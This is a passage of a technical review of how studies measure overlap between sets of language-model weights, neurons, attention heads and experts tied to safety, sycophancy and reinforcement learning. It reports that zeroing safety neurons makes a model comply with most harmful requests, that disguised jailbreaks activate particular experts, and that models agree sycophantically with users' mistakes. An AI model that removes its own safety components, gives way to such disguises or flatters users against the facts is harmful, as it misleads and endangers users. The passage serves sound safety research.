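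For every 1,000 weights in the union, about 290 are in the core. With a utility cutoff of 2%, the utility set contains about 193 of these 290 and 456 of the 1,000. Removing the utility weights leaves 97 in the core and 544 in the union, which gives an IoU of 0.18, the same as the observed value.

| Utility cutoff (safety cutoff 1%) | SNIP, observed | SNIP, normal model | Wanda, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
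| No removal | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 9% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

A shared factor alone is enough to produce the fall at the two smaller utility cutoffs. A fall also doesn't mean that safety and utility conflict. In the model, removing the set from an eleventh safety dataset like the other ten would lower the IoU to about 0.01, because that set would contain nearly the whole core, even though the datasets don't conflict. The fall grows as the removed set becomes more similar to the safety sets, so it mostly repeats what the ordinary overlap between safety and utility already shows.

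At a utility cutoff of 9%, the observed SNIP value is well above what the normal model predicts. For Wanda, raising the utility cutoff from 2% to 9% doesn't lower the IoU, so the extra utility weights must remove about equal shares of the remaining core and union. Some weights therefore seem to rank consistently high on safety data without ranking especially high for utility. This is perhaps the study's best sign of weights specific to the safety datasets. However, they may be specific to the wording of refusals, and the normal model could be wrong about weights whose safety and utility ranks differ this much.

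Some practical evidence suggests that removing shared units is worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues strengthened safety by training only the safety neurons, then fine-tuned the models on maths problems. After the maths training, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 38% of harmful requests, compared with 26% when the safety training had left out neurons that also matter for ordinary text, identified using Wikipedia articles. For Mistral-7B, leaving out these neurons lowered the rate from 72% to 41%. The researchers did not test leaving out an equal number of safety neurons at random, so the gain may come partly from training fewer neurons.

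### Fixed counts in the neuron-level method

SNIP and Wanda select a percentage of each matrix. For the neuron-level method, Li and colleagues used fixed counts from the method's published code. For each request, they selected the top 1,000 neurons in the query, key and value matrices and the top 2,000 in the up and down MLP matrices. These counts represent very different shares of the neurons in different models. The table uses the models' standard dimensions and counts each output of an attention matrix as one neuron, as Zhao and colleagues' formulas do.

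| Model | Query | Key and value | Up and down | Ten-way IoU | After removing utility neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 24% of 4,096 | 24% of 4,096 | 18% of 11,008 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24% of 4,096 | 98% of 1,024 | 14% of 14,336 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24% of 4,096 | 98% of 1,024 | 14% of 14,336 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28% of 3,584 | all 512 | 11% of 18,944 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

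The newer models have fewer key and value neurons because several query heads share them. In Llama-3 and Mistral, selecting the top 1,000 leaves out only 24 of the 1,024, and ten random sets of that size would have a ten-way IoU of 0.79. In Qwen, the cutoff exceeds the number of key or value neurons, so all of them would be selected for every request, harmful or not. If the code instead copies the shared keys and values to match the queries, there are as many key and value neurons as query neurons, and this problem does not arise. Neither paper gives the resulting selection fractions.

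These percentages apply to a single request, and the final safety set is smaller because a neuron must be selected for all 200 requests in a dataset. After 200 requests, random selection would leave essentially no neurons at 24%, but about nine in each key or value matrix at 98%, or roughly 570 across Llama-3-8B. Zhao and colleagues, who describe a score threshold rather than a fixed count, found 2,329 safety neurons in this model with 200 requests. Neurons selected by chance could therefore make up a noticeable part of the set if the pool really is 1,024.

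Because a neuron must be selected every time, the size of the set also depends on the number of requests. Zhao and colleagues found 8,912 safety neurons with 10 requests, 2,329 with 200 and 2,314 with 800, and concluded that 200 are enough. But this shows only that the count stabilizes as requests are added from one collection. Li and colleagues drew separate datasets of 200 requests for the same model and obtained a ten-way IoU of 0.58, so the choice of requests still affects which neurons are selected.

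A set of parameters can change with the dataset and still affect safety. When Zhao and colleagues set the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B-chat to zero, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 4% to 87%, compared with 6% when they zeroed an equal number of random neurons. The general ability score fell only from 36.5 to 34.8. Li and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, not as a refutation of such effects. They suggest that other neurons may take over when one region is frozen. If so, several different sets could each matter to safety.

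### Similar datasets select similar weights

To test whether a dataset's content affects which weights are selected, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. They measured how similar two datasets were in meaning by comparing the average embeddings (numerical representations of the text) of their requests. They correlated this similarity with the pairwise IoU after removing utility weights.

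For the two Llama-2 chat models, the correlation was strongest with Wanda, reaching 0.77, with p-values of about 0.01. With SNIP it was 0.68 on the 13B model (p = 0.03) but only 0.51 to 0.52 on the 7B model (p = 0.12 to 0.13). The neuron-level method gave weaker correlations, between 0.12 and 0.28. Li and colleagues infer that SNIP and Wanda are more sensitive than the neuron-level method to what the requests are about.

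The p-values make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The SNIP and Wanda correlations use ten pairs drawn from only five datasets, so one unusual dataset can influence four of the ten points. A test that shuffles the five dataset labels would account for the shared datasets, but with only 120 possible orders, its p-value could not go below 0.008.

Removing the utility weights barely changed the correlations. For Wanda on the 7B model with cutoffs of 1%, the correlation was 0.75 before and 0.77 after. The link between the subject of the requests and the selected weights therefore does not depend on the weights shared with utility. It may not depend on safety either, since harmless questions about gardening and tax law could also select different weights.

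## Weights changed by reinforcement learning: one overlap, three ways to normalise it

The sets compared so far contain weights chosen by an importance score. A set can instead consist of the weights that training changed. If two training runs change mostly the same weights, those weights may have a special role in what the model learned.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to copy given ones. They use the term broadly to include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the released models of their main comparison, reinforcement learning had changed 4% to 32% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. They found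 that different runs on the same starting model changed many of the same weights, and they suggest that the starting model already contains a partly transferable subnetwork.

### The same runs under different indices

Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as changed if its value moved by more than 0.00001. The number of changed weights can therefore differ greatly between two runs, so they report one-sided overlaps: the share of the first run's set that is also in the second's, and the reverse. If each set were picked uniformly at random, the expected value of each overlap would be the share of all weights that the other run changed, shown here in brackets.

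| What differs between the runs | Weights changed, first and second run | Share of first set in second | Share of second set in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The two one-sided figures for the data setting, 26.7% and 67.1%, are based on the same shared weights, which make up 9.8% of the model. The larger set's figure, 26.7%, could not have been above 40%, because the smaller set isn't big enough to cover more of the larger one.

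The next table gives the overlap as a share of the smaller set, then expresses it with three other indices. The chance-corrected overlap uses the size of the smaller set as the maximum possible overlap.

| What differs | Overlap, smaller set | Ratio to chance | Chance-corrected overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 61% | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Data | 67% | 1.83 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59% | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

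The last setting, where everything differs, has the lowest raw overlap but the highest ratio to chance. The corrected overlap is almost the same for the data setting and the last setting, and much lower for the seed setting. Of the four indices, only the Jaccard index ranks the seed setting first, as one would expect for two runs that differ only in their seed, but it also ranks the last setting slightly above the data setting. Nogueira and colleagues' index, which also penalises unequal sizes, ranks the seed setting first too (0.38, against 0.17 for the data setting and 0.30 for the last setting).

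That agreement is largely due to set size. The two seed runs changed equal numbers of weights, but in the data setting one run changed two and a half times as many as the other, so the Jaccard index could not exceed 0.40 even if the larger set contained the smaller. The second dataset may have led to fewer or smaller updates. Ranking the weights by how far they moved, and taking the same number from the top of each run's ranking, would separate how many weights a run changed from which ones it changed.

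The last setting also uses a different starting model. The seed and data runs began from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B. The last setting compares a DPO run with a run of PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate reasoning, and both began from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its ratio of 2.57 therefore doesn't show that changing the algorithm as well makes runs more alike. Training may change one model more consistently than the other, and the smaller sets make a higher ratio possible.

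Layer preferences probably explain little of the excess over chance in any setting. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all matrices had similar shares of changed weights, except the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. A stratified null would therefore be close to the uniform one.

### A threshold inside the number format

The threshold depends on the number format as well as the tolerance of 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number.

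| Weight size | Gap between stored values | Smallest stored change above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.000015 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000061 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00049 |

Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight and rounds it to bfloat16 for use. A weight that starts at a bfloat16 value must move half the gap to the next one before its rounded value changes. A movement of 0.00005 therefore changes the rounded value of a weight of 0.01 but not of a weight of 0.1.

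Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. They trained with the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight tends to move by about the learning rate whatever the size of its gradients. At their learning rate of 0.000003, the median weight in five models was 13 to 23 times too large for one such step to register, so it would change only if many steps pushed it the same way.

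*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that one update of a Qwen3 model changed over 99% of the weights in 32-bit precision, 2.4% in float16, under 1% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The training was the same in each case, so the size of the "subnetwork" depended largely on the number format.

The tolerance can matter just as much. For a model trained with KTO, another preference method, Mukherjee and colleagues counted 28% of weights as changed at a tolerance of 0.00000001 and 4% at 0.00001. The chance overlap of two such sets would fall from 28% to 4%. In bfloat16, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can change by less than 0.00001, so the six sevenths of changed weights that the looser tolerance excluded were all very small. For a DeepSeek maths model, the same change in tolerance made almost no difference.

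*What Broke & Why* (2026) set the threshold for counting a weight as changed at 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. In a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.015, this is 15 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. No weight reached the threshold, either in a fully fine-tuned model with 14.8 billion parameters or in a larger model trained with an adapter. The share of changed weights also depends on the length of training. In *PRISM* (2026), the share that had changed by more than 1% of their own size grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960.

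### Small weights and principal weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They counted a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.1% of its size, which in bfloat16 means any change in the stored value. They studied five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning on different data with several algorithms, and calculated a separate chance level for each matrix in one layer.

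The Jaccard indices between runs averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. These runs changed more than half of the weights in most matrices, so chance alone produces a high index. The chance-corrected overlap is only about 0.30 to 0.37, slightly below the 0.38 for Mukherjee and colleagues' two seeds, although the Jaccard index for those seeds was only 0.43. The attention output matrix has the lowest Jaccard index of the seven matrices and the highest corrected overlap.

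To see which weights change, Zhu and colleagues then compared the changed set with two sets computed from the starting model alone. These were the weights with the smallest absolute values and the "principal weights", whose entries are largest in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix. Earlier work had linked principal weights to reasoning ability, and Zhu and colleagues used them as a stand-in for directions in which the loss curves sharply.

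The changed weights overlapped with the small weights more than chance predicts, and with the principal weights less than chance predicts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the principal weights because the pretrained model's structure directs small updates elsewhere. In their account, bfloat16 makes this bias visible but does not cause it.

Below-chance overlap is stronger evidence of separation than overlap near chance, but the number format could produce some of the below-chance result here. Entries that are large in the low-rank approximation are often large in the original matrix too, and a large weight must move further before the change registers. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights that changed were mostly small, and that the overlap dropped considerably once they excluded these. Rounding would also produce this pattern, and excluding weights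 from a set lowers its overlap anyway. A better control, which they do not report, would be a matched null that compares principal weights with other weights of the same size.

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the model's structure directly. In two layers of a Qwen3-4B model, they rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in a way that leaves the model's outputs unchanged, then trained the model again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. However, a rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so a position that held a small weight may now hold a large one, and reordering attention heads moves the small weights to other positions. The overlap would therefore also fall to chance in those layers if weight size were its only cause.

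### How much of the overlap weight size could explain

Both runs in a comparison start from the same weights, so weight size is a shared factor, as it was for SNIP and Wanda, but here it favours small weights instead of large ones. A simple model can estimate how much weight size might contribute to the overlap.

The model here assumes that training moves every weight by a random, normally distributed amount, with the same spread whatever the weight's size, and that the movements in two runs are unrelated. The starting weights are also normally distributed, with the median sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky give for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are relatives of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained. The model applies the rounding and the tolerance, with the spread of the movements chosen so that each run changes the observed share of weights. Only the sizes of the starting weights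 link the two runs.

The table compares its predictions with the overlaps from three studies, as shares of the smaller set. The figures in the last three rows are converted from published Jaccard indices, assuming sets of equal size. Two of these rows are from *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which trained copies of a Qwen3-4B model separately on maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use.

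| Runs compared | Uniform chance | Weight size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, seed | 37% | 59% | 61% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, data | 37% | 72% | 67% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, seed, data and algorithm | 23% | 55% | 59% |
| Maths and coding, any stored change | 31% | 61% | 62% |
| Maths and coding, changes above 1% | 10% | 59% | 58% |
| Zhu and colleagues, query matrix | 60% | 71% | 73% |

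Weight size alone could therefore account for most of the excess over uniform chance in every row, and for all of it in two rows. This doesn't prove that it does, because two errors in the prediction may roughly cancel. Two runs on the same data must push many weights in similar directions, which would raise the overlap above the prediction. Real movements also vary more from weight to weight than they do in the model, which would lower the overlap.

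The two maths and coding rows also show how a tighter threshold can make the same pair of runs look more closely linked. When the threshold rises from any stored change to a change above 1%, the Jaccard index falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the ratio to chance triples from 2 to 6. The overlap fraction hardly changes. In the constructed example, this happened when the shared factor had a power-law tail with index 1. A relative change is the movement multiplied by one over the weight's size, and for normally distributed weights, one over the size has this kind of tail.

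*To Mix or To Merge* reports another result that fits the same explanation. The Jaccard index was between 0.45 and 0.48 for all ten pairs of domains in every matrix of the layer examined, so maths overlapped with instruction following about as much as with coding. The direction of the changes did depend on the domain, and was more similar among the three reasoning domains than between them and the other two. The set of changed weights omits this information because it records only whether a weight moved.

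Weight size may not explain all of Zhu and colleagues' evidence. The weights that changed in most of their five runs form stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. Either rows with unusually small weights or rows that many tasks use would produce stripes. To separate these explanations, one could group the weights by starting size and compare the runs within each group. None of these studies reports that comparison, so the share of the overlap that reflects learning is still unmeasured.

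### Whether the changed weights are needed

After ordinary training, Mukherjee and colleagues also started again from the same initial model and trained only the subnetwork of weights that had changed, with all the others frozen. With DPO, average accuracy was 41.9% for the restricted run and 40.3% for the full run. With PRIME, it was 72.2% and 69.8%. The restricted and full models had the same final values, within the tolerance, for 94.0% of weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME.

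Most of that agreement is by definition, because the frozen weights are the ones that full training had left within the tolerance. If these runs changed about as many weights as the released DPO and PRIME models did (19% and 23%), then roughly two thirds and three fifths of the trained weights matched, respectively. This is still considerable agreement, but much less than the 94.0% and 90.5% for all weights.

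The accuracy results show that the subnetwork is sufficient for learning the task. The experiment has no control that trains an equally large random set of weights, so it does not show that the subnetwork is special.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used a much smaller random control. They chose 1% of the weights in every matrix at random, froze the rest, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and an alphabetical sorting task. They repeated this with 20 different random sets, and nearly all the runs matched or exceeded full fine-tuning.

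The average Jaccard index between the random sets was about 0.005, as expected by chance for sets that each contain 1% of the weights. Although these sets shared almost no weights, they led to about the same accuracy.

A random 1% set leaves out about 99% of the weights that full training would have changed. The model can evidently learn these tasks with nearly all of those weights frozen, so a weight that changes during training is not necessarily needed. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two runs learned the same skill. They could learn the same skill by changing almost entirely different weights, as the random sets did, or change many of the same weights only because those weights were small to begin with.

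Adewuyi and colleagues trained the random sets with a learning rate 100 times higher than for full fine-tuning, so each trainable weight could move much further. Their result therefore shows that the same accuracy can be reached another way, but ordinary training may still depend on the weights it usually changes. They also saw more runs collapse, and they tested only small models for 100 to 150 steps. They expect training random sets to make models forget more of their earlier abilities, but they did not measure this. A safety researcher would want to know whether it does before treating two equally accurate solutions as interchangeable.

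Accuracy held up with 0.05% of the weights trainable but fell sharply at 0.01% and below, which is 150,000 weights or fewer in the larger model. This may reconcile the result with Sehanobish and Lovering's adapters, where training 10,000 random entries produced almost no learning but training the 10,000 top-scoring ones produced a great deal. The choice of weights seems to matter most when very few are trainable. Their spread across the model may also matter, since random sets did better than sets confined to the first or last layer, with 1% of the weights trainable in each case.

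Zhu and colleagues' training runs suggest that the choice of which weights to train has a modest effect even with large sets. After 500 steps, full training of their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 58.6% on four maths tests. Training only the principal half of the weights reached 55.4%, and training the other half reached 56.9%. Training a set of 74% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, reached 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for a random set of the same size in each layer. The paper doesn't list the untrained model's score beside these, so it is unclear what share of the improvement from training these gaps represent.

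None of the three studies froze exactly the weights that full training had changed and trained only the rest. A random 1% set still contains about 1% of the usual subnetwork, and Zhu and colleagues' principal half contains many weights that ordinary training changes. Freezing the whole changed set would test directly whether those weights are needed. The control would freeze an equally large set matched on weight size.

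## Attention heads and experts: when the cutoff fixes the chance level

A language model has billions of weights but only hundreds or thousands of attention heads or experts. A top-k set of heads or experts may have as few as 15 members, so a modest overlap between two sets can be due to chance. One common rule for choosing k also makes the overlap expected by chance nearly the same in every model.

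### Heads shared by sycophancy and true-false judgement

Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own slice of the block's matrices, and this slice determines which earlier words the head draws on and what it adds to the model's internal representation.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake (sycophancy) has registered the mistake. In the sycophancy prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the paper's "factual lying" task, the model judges whether a statement about a different question is true. A head's score for each task is the size of the difference between its average outputs for wrong and right answers.

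Pandey ranked all N heads of a model together and set K, the size of each top-K set, to the square root of N, rounded up. The expected overlap under the uniform null is K²/N, so the top-K sets from two unrelated rankings share about one head on average, regardless of model size. The ratio of observed to expected overlap therefore nearly equals the number of shared heads. The last three columns below are calculated from the published counts.

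| Model | Heads | K | Shared | Overlap fraction | Ratio to chance | Highest possible ratio | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 | 14 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% | 25 | 34 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 | 40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% | 47 | 71 | 0.66 |

Qwen2.5-72B has four times the ratio of Gemma-2-2B but a smaller overlap fraction. Phi-4's overlap fraction is less than half of Gemma's, yet its ratio is also higher. Pandey acknowledges that the square root of N inflates the ratio mechanically and reports the overlap fraction beside it.

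The overlap fraction is a better guide, but it isn't fully comparable between models either, because a square-root cutoff selects 7.2% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B and only 1.4% in Qwen2.5-72B. In the normal model from the constructed example, a correlation that matches Gemma's would give an overlap of 77% at the 7.2% cutoff and 70% at the 1.4% cutoff. By the rank correlation over all heads, which needs no cutoff, the two rankings agree slightly better in Qwen (0.97) than in Gemma (0.95).

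None of these overlaps is plausibly due to chance. When the expected overlap is one head, fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of random sets would share five or more. But five heads are a third of Gemma's set and only 7% of Qwen's, so a small p-value is again a poor measure of how large the overlap is.

Within a single model, the ratio again depends heavily on the cutoff. Pandey compared the same two tasks using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a large dictionary of components. With 65,536 features in Llama-3.1-8B, the top 10 for each task had two in common, which is 1,311 times chance. The top 500 had 229 in common, which is 60 times chance, even though the overlap fraction rose from 20% to 46%.

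Adding a third task inflates the ratio further. In Gemma-2-2B, only four heads were in the top 15 for each of sycophancy, true-false judgement and agreement with opinions. Three random sets of 15 heads would share 0.08 heads on average, so four is 51 times the chance level.

### What shuffling within layers rules out

The heads might overlap only because both tasks favour the same layers. To test this, Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer 10,000 times (a stratified null) and counted the shared heads each time. The observed overlap was significant at p < 0.0001 in all eight models tested, which is about the smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give.

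Shared layer preferences alone therefore don't explain the overlap in those models. They still make the ratios too high, because the paper calculates the ratios with the uniform null, even though it lists them beside p-values from this test. In Qwen2.5-72B, the shared heads lie in layers 50 to 79, which contain 1,920 heads. If both sets were spread evenly over these layers, they would share 2.7 heads by chance, and the ratio would be 18 instead of 47. A shared preference for some of these layers over others would lower the ratio further.

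Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey excluded from the head-by-head analysis, is an extreme case. The two tasks shared 8 of their top 15 heads, 70.5 times chance under the uniform null. However, the 32 heads in the first layer had outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominated both rankings. If both sets came entirely from that layer, they would share about seven heads (15²/32) by chance, so the shared layer would explain nearly the whole overlap. The top heads' outputs for the two tasks also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.06.

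Shuffling within layers does not control for heads that respond strongly to almost any contrast between prompts. Pandey's control tasks show their effect better. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5 when the true-false task was replaced with one that required no judgement of correctness. It stayed at 13 when the replacement did require such a judgement. Five heads is therefore a better baseline here than one, and the observed overlap is 2.6 times as large.

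This supports Pandey's view that the shared heads are related to correctness. It doesn't show that they cause sycophancy, because the sycophancy score compares wrong answers with right ones, whether or not the model agrees with the user. The evidence on causation comes from interventions. Setting the 13 shared heads of Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements stayed at about 70%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in larger models.

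Pandey also compared zeroing the shared heads with zeroing random heads whose output matrices had the same norm. Zeroing the shared heads had 6.4 times the effect in Gemma-2-2B but only 1.5 times in Mistral-7B. This control does not show how many heads two unrelated tasks would share if both rankings favoured heads with large outputs.

The choice of score also affects the overlap. Pandey ranked heads a second time by activation patching, which copies a head's activation from a right-answer prompt into a wrong-answer run and measures how the model's answer shifts. The top 15 heads for the two tasks then shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports the Llama overlap as 2.8 times chance, which would be correct for a model with Gemma's 208 heads. Llama has 1,024 heads, so the overlap is about 14 times chance, which is higher than the ratio for the 13 shared heads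 in the original Gemma comparison.

Other recent work on heads relies on the uniform null. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares important heads in a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and reports p-values of at most 7 × 10^−15 for sets of 10. It also reports a rank correlation and rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap over all cutoffs and gives more weight to the top ranks. These measures don't depend on a single cutoff, but they would also be higher if the important heads in both models tended to be in the same layers.

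### Experts that jailbreaks activate

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE, an open model of this kind, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and its router picks 8 per layer.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to find and retrain the experts behind successful jailbreaks. They paired harmful requests that the model refused with disguised versions that it answered. An expert's score is how often it is active on the disguised versions minus how often on the plain ones. They called the highest-scoring experts "safety-critical" and compared the sets for three kinds of disguise: altered characters, nested stories and persuasive rewriting.

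The Jaccard indices were 0.31, 0.35 and 0.38. Each set contains 128 of the 1,024 experts, so the index expected from uniform random selection is 0.07, and Liang and colleagues describe the overlap as about five times chance. The equivalent overlap fractions are 47%, 52% and 55%, which are only about four times the 12.5% expected by chance. The chance-corrected overlap is between 0.40 and 0.49.

The chance level also depends on whether experts are selected within each layer or across the whole model, and the paper describes both. According to its list of settings, the top 10–15% of experts were chosen in each layer. Its analysis of layers uses the top 128 in the whole model, chosen separately for each training batch, and 86–96% of these came from the first four layers. When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over batches before ranking, the top 128 were spread over all layers, with 4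 to 12 in each. The paper does not specify which sets produced the Jaccard indices.

| Possible source of the sets | Overlap expected by chance | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12.5% within each layer | 12.5% | 0.07 |
| Top 128 by averaged score | at most 16% | at most 0.08 |
| Top 128 in a single batch | about 40–45% | about 0.25–0.29 |

The last row assumes an even spread over the first four layers. If the sets came from single batches, the observed overlap would be only 1.1 to 1.4 times the stratified expectation. A fourth possibility, that the sets were pooled from all batches, can be ruled out because each pooled set contains 234 to 265 experts and nearly fills the first four layers, so any two would have a Jaccard index above 0.5.

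The score itself creates overlap, even when the spread over layers is equal. It subtracts activity on the plain requests, which are probably much the same for all three disguises, so an expert that is inactive on plain requests will tend to score high for every disguise. Suppose an expert's activity on the plain requests and on each kind of disguised request varies independently and by the same amount. Any two scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the normal model gives an overlap of 36% at this cutoff, nearly three times uniform chance, even if the disguises have nothing in common.

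Experts that are active on almost any input would be a larger problem for a score based on activity alone. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, ranked OLMoE's experts by average routing weight on exam questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and biology. The top 8 experts in a layer had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 between fields, so two fields typically shared about 93% of their top experts. They measured routing at the last token, so the shared exam format may have contributed to the overlap. *OLMoE* (2024) also reports uneven use of experts in some layers after instruction tuning. Liang and colleagues' subtraction largely removes this effect, because an expert equally active on both kinds of request scores zero.

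The subtraction doesn't remove effects of the disguise. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) compared OLMoE's routing on code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. Routing differed least across these categories in the early layers, which Avinash suggests respond mainly to wording and local structure. If the safety-critical experts are in those layers, they may be responding to unusual text, whether or not it is harmful. Harmless requests disguised in the same three ways would provide a baseline.

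Liang and colleagues also tested the selected experts by restoring their original weights after retraining, which lowered the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. This is a weak control because the retraining had changed only selected experts, so most of the random ones had nothing to restore. Their ablation with randomly chosen experts is a more useful comparison. It lowered general ability and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

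### Searching for the best cutoff

The square-root rule at least fixes K in advance. A researcher who tries several cutoffs and reports the best one will find impressive overlaps more often than the p-value implies.

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) asked whether heads that copy words in English also matter for tasks without language. Bektursun gave two scores to each of the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. The first score measures how strongly the head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. The second is the increase in errors on four tasks, such as copying and addition, after zeroing that head alone. For these tasks, Bektursun trained a small interface that let the frozen layers process strings of bits.

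Four of the heads that did the most damage when zeroed ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st for word copying. The p-value for this overlap depends heavily on how many heads the top word-copying set includes.

| K | How many of the four are in the top K | p-value, uniform null |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.055 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.012 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.0006 |
| 38 | 4 | 0.0013 |
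| 45 | 4 | 0.0027 |

Increasing K from 30 to 31 adds one head and divides the p-value by about 20. Above K = 31, the p-value rises again because a larger set is more likely to contain all four heads by chance. Bektursun used K = 38, the result of a threshold of 1.5 times the average word-copying score, and states that this threshold was set in advance.

To allow for the possibility of a search, Bektursun also ran a permutation test that repeats the choice of K on shuffled data:

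1. Keep the four heads from the zeroing experiment fixed.
2. Shuffle the word-copying scores among the 192 heads, which breaks any link between the two measurements.
3. Try every cutoff allowed in the search (30, 38 and 50) on the shuffled scores and keep the best result.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the best shuffled result is at least as good as the best real one.

The p-value is the share of shuffles in that count. It was 0.0013 with K fixed at 38. Searching over three cutoffs raised it to 0.0037, and also searching over three attention scores raised it to 0.013.

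Gröger and colleagues give the general rule that the null distribution must include every step that selects the reported result. They studied searches for the most similar pair of layers across two networks. The maximum similarity rises with the number of pairs, even if the networks are unrelated. Their correction applies the same shuffle to all pairs and recomputes the maximum after each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

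A search over cutoffs should choose the best result by p-value, because the number of heads found always favours the largest K. The search that gave 0.0037 probably used the number of heads, since its result is close to 0.0042, the probability that four random heads are all in the top 50. The smallest p-value at any K is 0.00057, at K = 31. Four random heads would do at least as well at some cutoff if all four were in the top 31, three were in the top 11, or two were in the top 2. The probability that at least one of these happens is 0.0014. Searching every possible cutoff multiplies the p-value by only about 2.4, because neighbouring cutoffs select mostly the same heads.

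The choice of the four heads is a bigger problem. The zeroing experiment identified five, and the fifth ranked 114th for word copying. Bektursun reports a p-value of 0.006 for finding four of the five in the top 38, but the permutation tests use only those four. If the test counts heads as described above, the p-value would be about 0.05 with all five heads and the widest search, which covers three cutoffs and three attention scores.

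The shuffles also mix scores across all six layers, although three of the four heads are in layer 27. If both word copying and damage from zeroing are concentrated there, the overlap could arise without any link between the two in individual heads. Bektursun treats the result as a pattern across the six layers and reports evidence against a link within layer 26. When a model using only that layer controlled a simulated robot arm, zeroing the heads with higher word-copying scores tended to do less damage. Shuffling the scores within layers, as Pandey did, would show how much of the original overlap depends on layer 27.

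## Safety and helpfulness neurons: rank correlation and a test by intervention

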